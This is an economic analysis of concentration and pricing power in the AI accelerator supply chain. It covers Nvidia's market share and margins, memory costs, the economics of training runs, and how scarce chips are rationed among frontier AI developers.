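# How accelerator market concentration and pricing power shape the pace of frontier AI training

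## Who makes the chips that train frontier models?

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers train them on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, and an American company, Nvidia, designs most of the world's supply. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was about three quarters. Critics argue that this situation slows growth in the computing power behind new models, favours the largest AI companies and gives chip vendors influence over safety. These arguments all start from the claim that very few firms control something every developer needs, though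 the number of firms depends a good deal on what one counts.

### What an accelerator does

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The developer feeds in a batch of text as numbers, and the chips multiply these through the weights to produce predictions, then compare the predictions with the actual text. A second pass runs backwards through the model to calculate how far, and in which direction, each weight should move to reduce the error. The chips adjust the weights slightly and repeat the process with the next batch. Almost all of this is multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. Most of the multiplications can run at the same time, so a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units does them much faster than an ordinary processor with a few dozen sophisticated ones.

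By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or a fragment of one). A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, all of them in use, and ten trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so one H100 would need about 960 years. A hundred thousand H100s would need three and a half days at their theoretical peak. Real clusters run well below that peak, partly because each chip handles only a slice of the model or the data and must constantly exchange results with the others. At a third of the peak, the run would take ten or eleven days.

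In this report, frontier training means the whole development of a leading model, including experiments and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. The definition covers more than the final run because most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI.

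To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's, so Nvidia's later GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two thirds of one. The conversion is rough because, as Epoch AI notes, chips with the same rating differ in memory and software stability, though the comparison is more reliable for training than for other uses.

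### From designer to developer

Nvidia designs its processors but owns no plants to make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, prints the designs onto silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), which measures the layers of the AI supply chain on one scale, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip manufacturing at 92%.

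Every accelerator also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, because a fast processor is of little use if the weights reach it slowly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of this memory. TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, the separate step that joins the processor and memory into one accelerator, under the name CoWoS. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity holds up finished accelerators even when there are processors to spare.

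Server makers then build the accelerators into machines. Many of these manufacturers are Taiwanese, and direct customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. Nvidia's newest product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack that links 72 processors. Its early recipients include the hyperscalers Google, Microsoft and Oracle and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. Hyperscalers, which also include Amazon and Meta, are the largest owners of data centres, while neoclouds are younger companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. AI developers such as OpenAI rent the machines by the hour or, more often, under contracts of several years.

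Nvidia and its nearest American rival, AMD, are merchant vendors, meaning they sell accelerators to other companies. Google and Amazon design in-house chips, mainly for their own data centres. Google's line is the TPU, and Amazon's current line is Trainium. Hardly any company does this alone. The Machine Behind AI, an unsigned online guide, lists Broadcom as Google's design partner and TSMC as the manufacturer of the TPU. A company that uses in-house chips instead of Nvidia's therefore still depends on TSMC.

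The distinction between merchant and in-house chips is also starting to become less clear. Google rents TPUs to outside customers through its cloud, and Broadcom plans to sell TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Google's eighth TPU generation has separate chips for training and for inference (running a finished model for users), according to the broker GO Markets.

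### Which developers use which chips

The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates, with 90% ranges, of the capacity that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Capacity in use | Main chips | Where the capacity comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Nvidia | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Google TPU | Google's own data centres |
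| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Amazon Trainium, Google TPU, Nvidia | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Nvidia | Meta's own data centres |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Nvidia | Its own data centres |

These figures cover inference as well as training, and OpenAI's capacity in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving users. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts of electrical power, whereas the estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo to OpenAI's investors in which OpenAI guessed at its competitor's capacity.

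Anthropic is a useful test of whether a developer can do without Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks Amazon's Trainium2 chips plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's fleet in late 2025. About 700,000 of them were at one Amazon campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier. But Anthropic still uses Nvidia chips, and in 2026 it added capacity from CoreWeave and from SpaceX, which now rents out some of the data centres it built for xAI.

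Google holds the equivalent of about five million H100s, and TPUs supply almost four million of these, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nvidia supplies most of the capacity at each of the other hyperscalers. Microsoft and Meta also have their own chips, but make far fewer than Google or Amazon.

### Nvidia's share: 86% or 65%?

Akimitsu reports that Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, based on analysts' estimates for 2025, but does not say whether the analysts counted revenue or chips. Nvidia's share is much lower in Epoch AI's data on computing capacity. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's total at around 20 million. That makes Nvidia's share about 65%, with Google's TPUs at 18% to 20%.

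Most of the gap probably comes from in-house chips. When Google installs a TPU in its own data centre, the chip isn't sold at a market price, so a tally of chip sales can easily miss it. Epoch AI's own numbers allow a rough test. Subtracting the TPUs (a little under 4 million H100-equivalents) and the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon had deployed by early 2026 (about 0.9 million H100-equivalents) leaves around 15 million, and Nvidia's 13 million are about 85% of that. Given the error bars, the closeness of the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the two figures describe the same industry with and without Google's and Amazon's own supply.

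Price may also affect estimates of market share. If analysts measured share by revenue, a vendor with a high margin would have a larger share than if they measured it by computing power.

Newer evidence does not change the picture much. Epoch AI's running tally of chip production puts Nvidia at over 60% of total capacity, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The tally includes chips from years ago, but it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which implies that some 70% of the stock at any moment is less than a year old. A large shift towards TPUs or Trainium would therefore show up quickly in these shares.

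A third estimate counts only the capacity of frontier developers. OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which rely mainly on Nvidia, account for about 55% of the capacity in the table. Anthropic's Nvidia chips would add less than ten percentage points. Nvidia's share therefore seems to be roughly 55% to 65%, assuming Google DeepMind runs wholly on TPUs.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The recipe is to square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

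HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by summing the squares of firms' percentage market shares, which gives large firms much more weight than small ones. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is often easier to interpret. Since 2023, American agencies have treated markets scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated, down from a threshold of 2,500 in their 2010 guidelines.

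Akimitsu gives only the leading share for accelerators, not an index, but we can estimate the index from that share. Nvidia's 86% contributes 86² = 7,396, and the remaining 14% can add at most 14² = 196, if a single rival holds all of it, so the index lies between about 7,400 and 7,600. With the capacity shares, Nvidia contributes 65² = 4,225 and Google between 324 and 400, for a total of about 4,600. The smaller designers could add 200 or 300 at most.

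| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | 63% (top three firms together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Accelerators, by capacity | 65% | about 4,600 | 2.2 |
| Accelerators, by analysts' market share | 86% | about 7,400 | 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |

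Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises from AI models back towards raw materials. Accelerators fit this pattern on either measure: they are far more concentrated than the cloud companies that rent them out, and less concentrated than the packaging they depend on. The cloud figure deserves some caution because it covers revenue from all kinds of cloud services. Ownership of installed AI chips is more concentrated, and Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers own 71% of them.

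### Why a high index does not prove market power

Economists once inferred market power from the number of firms in an industry. In a survey of the literature, Akimitsu explains why most no longer do. Steven Berry and colleagues warned in 2019 against reviving this inference and called for studying particular industries instead. Carl Shapiro added that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, so the important question is why it rose.

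In accelerators, an 86% share has at least two possible explanations. Nvidia's chips may train models faster per dollar than anyone else's, or customers may stay because moving their software to another vendor's chips would cost too much, which is known as lock-in. A rival with a better chip could win the market in the first case and might fail in the second, but the index would be the same in both. High profits do not show which explanation is right either. Chad Syverson, another economist Akimitsu cites, stressed that estimates of markups from company accounts rest on strong assumptions.

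How concentrated a market appears can depend entirely on how it is defined. One study in Akimitsu's survey found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Another found that the median concentration index in narrowly defined markets declined between 1994 and 2019, contrary to the common view that American industry has become more concentrated. Akimitsu argues that the market boundaries are clear in the AI supply chain because each layer is a single step for which customers have few or no substitutes. This is convincing for lithography machines but much less so for accelerators, which Akimitsu does not include among the examples. If a TPU or a Trainium chip is a real substitute for an Nvidia GPU, the market includes them and 65% is the better figure. Anthropic's fleet suggests that they are substitutes for at least one very capable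 developer. A small laboratory with no engineers to spare for a second kind of chip may face a market closer to the 86% figure.

In China, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power, at least on paper specifications, after the United States tightened export controls. Worldwide market shares therefore don't describe China or the rest of the world very well.

The index also doesn't measure how much a concentrated supplier can raise its customers' costs. Akimitsu shows that this depends on the input's share of total cost. If an input makes up half the cost of a product, a 10% rise in its price raises the cost of the product by about 5%. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, for an index of 9,804, but a chip contains so little gallium that even a large price rise would hardly affect its cost. The danger is a cut in supply. Accelerators are one of the largest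 items in the cost of an AI data centre, so an increase in their price raises the developer's costs much more. A low index would not guarantee low prices either, because when every manufacturer has sold out, even a small one can earn a scarcity rent, a profit that exists because supply is physically limited.

### The buyers are few as well

Nvidia's power over price also depends on who its customers are. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, one direct customer accounted for 16% of Nvidia's revenue. Over the first half of its financial year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13%. Five direct customers accounted for 70% of what Nvidia was owed at the end of July.

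These percentages count direct customers, meaning whoever buys from Nvidia first, which may be a server maker or a distributor that passes the machines on. Nvidia's split by type of customer is a better guide to the final buyers. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the October quarter, or 56%. For 2025, Epoch AI attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle. Squaring and adding those shares gives a buyers' concentration index of only about 830. The largest customers matter a great deal to Nvidia, but each depends on Nvidia more than Nvidia depends on it. Their size does seem to get them lower prices, as Epoch AI assumes in its model that hyperscalers pay less than the average customer.

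It is less clear whether Nvidia's dependence on a few large customers is growing. The Information's *Nvidia's Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* describes the company's sales as increasingly reliant on a handful of companies, some of which may cut back. The filings suggest that this dependence has eased somewhat over the past year. Hyperscalers made up 59% of data-centre revenue in the July quarter of 2025 and 55% a year later. In the 2025 quarter, the two largest direct customers made up 23% and 16% of revenue.

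None of these figures includes developers who rent chips. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. Epoch AI thinks this is OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which buy chips from Nvidia, so a change in OpenAI's plans could affect several of Nvidia's customers at once.

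## How much of the cost of training is the chip vendor's margin?

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, customers paid Nvidia $115.8 billion for products that cost it about $29 billion to make. On Nvidia's own estimates, this margin is as much as half the cost of building a data centre around its newest systems. It may be about 40% of the cost of a single training run for a developer that owns its machines, but only 10% or 20% for one that rents them, because the cloud company also takes a margin. Public evidence on this is thin, so several of the calculations below use assumed round numbers.

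### What gross margin measures

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the October quarter, or $86.6 billion in gross profit. Customers paid about $4 for every $1 of direct cost, which is mostly what Nvidia pays TSMC, the memory makers and other suppliers. Direct cost excludes operating expenses of $9.2 billion (8% of revenue), which were chiefly for research and development. After those expenses, Nvidia had an operating income of $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

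Economists usually describe pricing power, the ability to hold price well above cost without losing most customers, with the Lerner index:

L = (P − MC) / P

The Lerner index is (P − MC)/P, where P is the price and MC is marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Gross margin replaces marginal cost with the average direct cost of everything sold in the period, which can be quite different. Nvidia buys memory under contracts that run for several years. If some of those contracts fixed prices before the current shortage, one more chip with memory at today's price costs more to make than the average chip, so gross margin overstates the Lerner index.

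Accounting charges can instead lower the reported margin. Nvidia's gross margin was 60.5% in the quarter to April 2025 and 72.4% in the next (NVIDIA, 2025). The first figure was low mainly because of a $4.5 billion charge for the H20, a chip designed for China, after the American government restricted its export. It is therefore not evidence of a collapse in Nvidia's pricing power.

Any chip company also needs some gross margin to recover its design costs, but this explains only a small part of Nvidia's margin at its present size. Nvidia was smaller when it designed today's chips, but even a year earlier its operating expenses were only about 10% of revenue.

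The margin also doesn't show how much of the profit is scarcity rent. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts in August 2026 that customers' forecasts implied sales would double the following year, but that Nvidia expected to have enough supply for growth of about 70%, according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia's output is therefore limited by supply, whereas the textbook rule for inferring a monopolist's power from its margin assumes that the firm can make as many units as it likes.

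### What a B200 costs to make

Nvidia's B200 chip belongs to Blackwell, the generation before Vera Rubin. It is usually quoted as costing about $6,400 to make and selling for $30,000 to $40,000. The cost estimate comes from an Epoch AI model that gives each uncertain input a range, repeatedly draws random values from those ranges and adds up the resulting costs. The estimate can be roughly checked by hand using the central inputs.

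| Item | Basis | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Two logic dies | $17,000 wafer, about 65 dies on each, 60% of them good | $870 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 192 gigabytes at $15 each | $2,880 |
| Dies and memory lost in faulty packages | 80% of packages pass | $940 |
| Packaging and final components | What remains of $6,400 | $1,710 |

The logic dies, which do the arithmetic, each measure about 800 square millimetres. That is very large for a chip, so a single defect wastes a lot of silicon. If the finished package fails its test, the dies and memory are lost, so Epoch AI divides their cost by the share of packages that pass. That share is one of the least certain numbers in the model, with a range of 65% to 95%. The losses are about $200 per chip if 95% pass and about $2,000 if 65% pass, which is more than twice the cost of the dies.

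Epoch AI has no price for the packaging of one chip, so it derives one from TSMC's advanced packaging revenue. It estimates how much of this revenue comes from CoWoS and how much of the CoWoS revenue comes from Nvidia, then divides the result by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips. Assembly, testing and final components, such as the circuit board and power delivery, are additional costs.

The table's figure for packaging and final components is what remains after subtracting the other items from the total, so the table alone can't confirm the total. In separate estimates by Epoch AI, these two items made up about a quarter of component cost in late 2025 and about a third in early 2024, across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Applying those proportions to the B200 gives a total of roughly $6,200 to $7,100, so the $6,400 figure looks sound. This check is not fully independent, because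 both sets of estimates come from Epoch AI.

The price is harder to confirm because Nvidia publishes no price list and large customers probably pay less than small ones. At $30,000 the gross margin on the chip would be 79%, and at $40,000 it would be 84%.

Both figures are above Nvidia's company-wide margin of about 75%. Epoch AI's explanation is that Nvidia earns most of its Blackwell revenue from larger assemblies, such as boards with several GPUs or trays that combine GPUs with ordinary processors, and probably earns a lower margin on the added parts. A small amount of added parts would be enough to close the gap. A chip that costs $6,400 to make and sells for $35,000 brings in $28,600 of gross profit, a margin of 82%. If Nvidia added $3,100 of other parts and sold them at cost, its gross profit would stay the same but the overall margin would fall to 75%.

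### Where $100 of data-centre spending goes

People in the industry measure data centres by electrical capacity. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on the August call that a gigawatt of data centre cost about $60 billion, compared with about $30 billion some five years earlier. He put Nvidia's "revenue opportunity" in each gigawatt at $18 billion for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. On these figures, Nvidia's share of the spending has risen from 60% to 67%.

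The next table combines this 67% with Nvidia's results for the October quarter and Epoch AI's breakdown of component costs in late 2025.

| Recipient | Share of each $100 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, operating profit | $45 |
| Nvidia, research and other operating expenses | $5 |
| Memory makers | $11 |
| TSMC and other component suppliers | $6 |
| Builders, server makers, suppliers of power and cooling equipment, and others | $33 |

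The split among Nvidia's suppliers is the roughest part of the estimate. The calculation counts all of Nvidia's direct costs as chip components, but some of the money goes on network equipment, ordinary processors and racks, so it probably overstates the component suppliers' shares. However, memory prices have risen since late 2025, which would raise the memory makers' share.

The estimate that Nvidia's gross profit takes $50 of each $100 spent is probably too high for most training clusters. The $40 billion is what Nvidia could earn if a customer bought everything it offers, including network equipment and Groq chips, which speed up inference and which Huang expects only some data centres to need. Kress said a planned OpenAI site in Ohio would have 4.25 gigawatts of capacity and could hold about 1.5 million GPUs in each generation, or some 350,000 per gigawatt. At $40 billion per gigawatt,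 Nvidia would collect over $110,000 for each GPU, about three times the price usually quoted for a B200. Rubin chips will cost more than Blackwell chips such as the B200, but a good part of that sum must be for other equipment. If a customer spent $30 billion of the $60 billion with Nvidia, Nvidia's gross profit would be $37 of each $100.

Huang's total is also imprecise. Later in the same call he mentioned "$50 billion data centers" without naming a generation of chips. He was addressing investors, so he also had an incentive to present Nvidia's share as large. An independent cost breakdown would be more useful than refining these numbers.

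Electricity is a small cost by comparison. A gigawatt of capacity in constant use consumes 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $525 million a year, so five years of power would add a little over $4 to the $100. A shortage of grid power can still delay a data centre.

Customers could pay Nvidia more per gigawatt and still pay less per calculation. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin produces 30 times as much output per megawatt as the most recent Blackwell systems. This is the vendor's own figure and seems to describe inference rather than training, but even a far smaller gain would outweigh the rise from $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt.

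### From the data centre to a training run

A developer that owns its chips uses them for many runs, so it has to spread their cost over their working life. This is depreciation. In its simplest form:

cost of a run = chip-hours × (capital cost per chip ÷ hours of useful life + electricity per hour)

The hypothetical trillion-weight model discussed earlier would take 100,000 H100s ten or eleven days to train, or about 25 million chip-hours. If each H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, a gigawatt supports about 714,000 of them. Huang's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt is then $42,000 per chip, of which Nvidia receives about $25,000. Over five years of constant use, the $42,000 comes to 96 cents an hour, and electricity adds about 8 cents. The whole run would cost about $26 million, including $11 million of gross profit for Nvidia at a 75% margin.

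If the owner expects to replace its chips after only three years, the hardware cost of the same run rises from $24 million to $40 million. Nvidia's share of the total hardly changes, because its margin and the other costs are all spread over fewer hours.

Most developers rent at least part of their capacity at market prices. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese article on Nvidia's November call with analysts, reports that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, even though Vera Rubin was already shipping in volume. The table shows how this affects the hypothetical run, assuming an original rent of $2 an hour.

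| How the developer gets the chips | Cost of the run | Nvidia's gross profit as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Owns them for five years | $26 million | 41% |
| Rents at $2 an hour | $51 million | 22% |
| Renews the lease at $4 an hour | $101 million | 11% |

Nvidia's profit is $11 million in every row because it earned its margin when it sold the chips. The increase in rent goes to the cloud company, which has to cover financing, staff and idle time but also earns extra profit because chips are scarce, even on those it bought years ago. Nvidia's margin therefore doesn't explain why the developer's rent doubled, though Nvidia's inability to supply enough new chips is one reason the old ones have kept their value. Nvidia has also begun to take a share of some neoclouds' rental revenue in return for guaranteeing part of it, so in future it may keep earning money from chips after it sells them.

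These shares exclude the cost of staff and data. If those costs made up a quarter of a model's total cost, for example, Nvidia's share would fall from 41% to 31%. The experiments before the final run use chip-hours priced at the same rates, so including them raises the computing cost without changing the vendor's share of it.

### The memory makers

Memory makers, like Nvidia, have pricing power. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounted for 52% of the component cost of the four main American designers' AI chips in early 2024 and 63% in late 2025. These estimates carry considerable uncertainty, and the ranges for the two dates would overlap if every component's cost were at an unfavourable extreme. But they don't overlap if only the cost of memory is uncertain (48% to 56%, then 60% to 67%), so the rise is probably real.

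Spending on AI chip components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Much of the growth in memory spending reflects quantity rather than price. Nvidia's B300, for instance, has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, up from 141 in the earlier H200. Memory's growing share of cost up to 2025 is therefore weak evidence of pricing power on its own.

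Later events are better evidence. All three memory makers had effectively sold out by the spring of 2026, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. SK Hynix's operating margin, which unlike gross margin also deducts research and overheads, rose from 35% in 2024 to 49% in 2025.

Nvidia kept its own gross margin from falling for about a year as input costs rose. In November 2025, Kress said that these costs were increasing but that Nvidia was working to keep its margin in the "mid-seventies", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). NVIDIA (2026) reported a margin of 74.9% in the quarter to April 2026 and 75.0% in the next quarter. In August, Kress told analysts that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia had expected and were "headed even higher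 into next year". She forecast that the margin would fall to a low of 71% to 72% in the quarter to January 2027, then rise to 72% to 73% in the next financial year, once price increases that Nvidia had already agreed took effect.

Huang has since resigned, and Kress is interim chief executive (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). Nvidia's November outlook, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), again forecasts a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the January quarter, on revenue of about $130 billion. That would bring in about $93 billion of gross profit, more than in the October quarter, but the January quarter is a week longer, so gross profit per week would be almost exactly flat. Nvidia's forecasts may also be cautious, since it predicted a margin of about 74% for the October quarter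 and achieved 74.8%.

### Who pays for dearer memory?

Before the August call, companies that assemble servers for Microsoft, Google, Oracle and others had warned customers that systems with Nvidia's chips would in many cases cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. Amazon's cloud business had already raised its GPU prices by 20%.

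박 (2026) explains in *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화* that Nvidia finds it hard to raise prices on orders it has already agreed, so for now it bears the extra cost of memory itself. It intends to build that cost into the price of new orders. Stanciuc is therefore only partly right to argue that Nvidia, with a margin of about 75%, could have absorbed the cost and is choosing not to.

How much of the higher memory cost Nvidia passes on makes a large difference to customers. Suppose a system costs Nvidia $25 and sells for $100, a margin of 75%. If more expensive memory raises the cost to $28.50 and the price stays the same, the margin drops to 71.5%, the middle of the January forecast. To get back to 75%, Nvidia would have to charge $114, so customers would pay $4 more for each extra dollar Nvidia spent on memory. If Nvidia added only the $3.50 to its price, its profit per system would stay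 at $75 and its margin would be 72.5%, the middle of its target for the following year.

The target is therefore consistent with Nvidia passing on its costs dollar for dollar, but also with Nvidia increasing its profit per system. If Nvidia raised its own prices by 15%, a margin of 72.5% would leave it with $83 per system instead of $75, even though its percentage margin would be lower than before. The 15% applies to whole servers, including any memory the assemblers buy for themselves, so Nvidia's own increase may well be smaller. Without Nvidia's actual unit costs, we can't tell from the margin target or the server prices whether its profit per system is rising.

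Nvidia's supply commitments, which are binding promises to buy inputs and production capacity in advance, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. 박 reports that multi-year memory contracts were a major cause. The total equals more than three years of Nvidia's direct costs at the October quarter's rate. These contracts secure memory that competitors also want, but a buyer with real power over its suppliers would have little need to promise so much.

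### AMD's margin and the price of a TPU

AMD reported a gross margin of 49% for 2024, so its customers paid about $2 for each $1 of direct cost. If Nvidia had sold at that margin in the October quarter, its customers would have paid half as much for the same products, and a data centre in which Nvidia's equipment makes up two thirds of the cost would have been a third cheaper. This calculation does not show whether anyone could have bought more chips.

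The comparison with AMD has weaknesses. AMD's gross margin covers processors for personal computers and game consoles as well as accelerators, and the company does not report one for AI chips alone. A higher margin can also reflect a better chip rather than lock-in.

Google avoids Nvidia's margin by using its own TPUs, but it pays a margin to Broadcom, its design partner. Neither company publishes the price. Broadcom's overall gross margin is a poor guide to its margin on TPUs because it also sells a lot of business software. But in December 2025, Broadcom forecast that its overall gross margin would fall by about a percentage point as AI chips became a larger share of its sales, which implies that its margin on AI chips is lower than on its other products.

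If a TPU cost as much to make as a B200 and Broadcom kept a gross margin of 60%, Google would pay $16,000 for the chip, against the $30,000 to $40,000 usually quoted for a B200. Google would also have to employ its own chip designers and write its own software, which is worthwhile only for a company that installs chips in very large numbers.

Although Google designs its own TPUs, it still pays the margins of the memory makers and of TSMC, which had a gross margin of 56% in 2024. A developer such as Anthropic that rents TPUs from Google's cloud also pays whatever margin Google adds, so it may not benefit from the saving on the chip.

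## Who gets chips when there are not enough?

If demand for Nvidia's products doubles next year and supply grows by only 70%, as the company's August forecast implied, about 15% of the demand at current prices will go unmet. Nvidia could raise prices until enough buyers drop out, but it has mostly held prices down and chosen which buyers to supply.

This gives Nvidia a form of power that its gross margin doesn't measure. A customer benefits when it pays less for a chip than the chip is worth to it, and Nvidia decides who gets that benefit by choosing which customers receive scarce chips, how many and when.

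The price rise that would make rationing unnecessary depends on how sensitive buyers are to price. If each 1% increase cut demand by 1%, an increase of about 18% would close a 15% gap. If each 1% increase cut demand by only half a percent, Nvidia would have to charge about 38% more. Demand forecasts made during a shortage may be too high because, as Fortune (2024) noted during an earlier shortage, customers who suspect a vendor of playing favourites may order more than they need. The true gap could therefore be smaller.

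### Did Nvidia price below the market?

*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, May 2026), from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the fullest case that Nvidia and TSMC barely changed their prices while the value of computing rose steeply. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 40% since October 2025, and memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. Yet the capital cost per watt of Nvidia's systems was almost flat, at $37.40 for the GB300 generation and $38.10 for Vera Rubin, even though performance per watt had more than doubled.

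The 40% rise is measured from the market's lowest point, so part of it is recovery. Epoch AI estimated that by late May, GPU rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026, and thought the most likely cause was demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. Prices seem to have kept rising after that, because customers were renewing Hopper leases in November at up to twice the original price.

Higher rents don't prove that new chips are too cheap, though, because a shortage of data centres with electricity would also raise rents on installed chips. A new chip that can't be plugged in is no substitute for one already running. In that case, Nvidia might be charging all that its customers could afford, with the extra profit going to whoever controls the powered sites.

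Nishball and colleagues get closer to an answer by working out a floor and a ceiling for the rent of a Vera Rubin GPU. The floor is the rent at which a neocloud earns its usual return on a new project, about 15.6% a year over five years. At Nvidia's prices in May, that was $4.92 an hour. The ceiling is the rent at which a customer would do just as well with the older GB300:

ceiling = hourly rent of the old chip per unit of speed × speed of the new chip

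A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. A GB300 rented for about 70 cents an hour per petaflop, and a Vera Rubin GPU is rated at about 17.5 petaflops for 8-bit training, so the ceiling for a Vera Rubin is $12.25 an hour. The wide gap between $4.92 and $12.25 is the evidence of underpricing. Nishball and colleagues calculate that Nvidia could have raised its server prices by about 40% and kept customers' cost per calculation below the long-run trend.

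Their numbers also give a rough value for a place in Nvidia's queue. In one scenario, a neocloud rents out its Vera Rubin GPUs at $8.00 an hour and earns 38% a year. That price is $3.08 above the floor, or about $27,000 a year for each GPU in constant use. For a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, getting chips at Nvidia's price would be worth around $270 million a year.

Nishball and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is theoretical. It relies on advertised speeds and assumes the GB300's rent stays fixed, although a large supply of faster chips would push it down. The claim of flat prices is also hard to reconcile with Jensen Huang's figures for Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt, which rise by 60% from Blackwell to Vera Rubin. SemiAnalysis's $38.10 per watt, or $38.1 billion per gigawatt, is even less than the $40 billion Huang gave for Nvidia's products alone, though his figure included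 everything a customer could buy from Nvidia.

Nvidia's prices have also moved since May, with server makers warning of increases of more than 15% from early 2027. The case that Nvidia underprices its chips was therefore probably strongest in the first half of 2026. It still holds to some extent, because Nvidia expects to turn away orders, which it would not expect at a price that cleared the market.

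### Why charge less than buyers would pay?

Nishball and colleagues suggest that Nvidia is partly worried about competition authorities. A sharp rise in its margin would draw attention when several of them are already examining the company. American law lets a lawful monopolist charge a high price, but European Union law can treat an unfairly high price as an abuse of a dominant position. Holding prices down does not remove the legal risk, because rationing raises awkward questions about who got the chips and why.

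Nishball and colleagues think raising memory prices is safer for Nvidia than charging some customers more for GPUs, because Nvidia faces antitrust concerns over GPUs but not over memory. On Vera Rubin systems, the CPU memory comes in removable modules, so Nvidia can list it separately from the rest of the board. They think Nvidia could take a 60% margin on these modules, which would mean a price of $25 per gigabyte at their assumed cost of $10.

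Huang gives a different reason. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder because doing so is "a bad business practice", and that customers should be able to depend on a quoted price whatever happens to demand. This makes commercial sense, because customers plan data centres years ahead and each increase in Nvidia's price gives a hyperscaler more reason to design its own chips. TSMC has likewise held its prices fairly steady for years, even when its plants were full.

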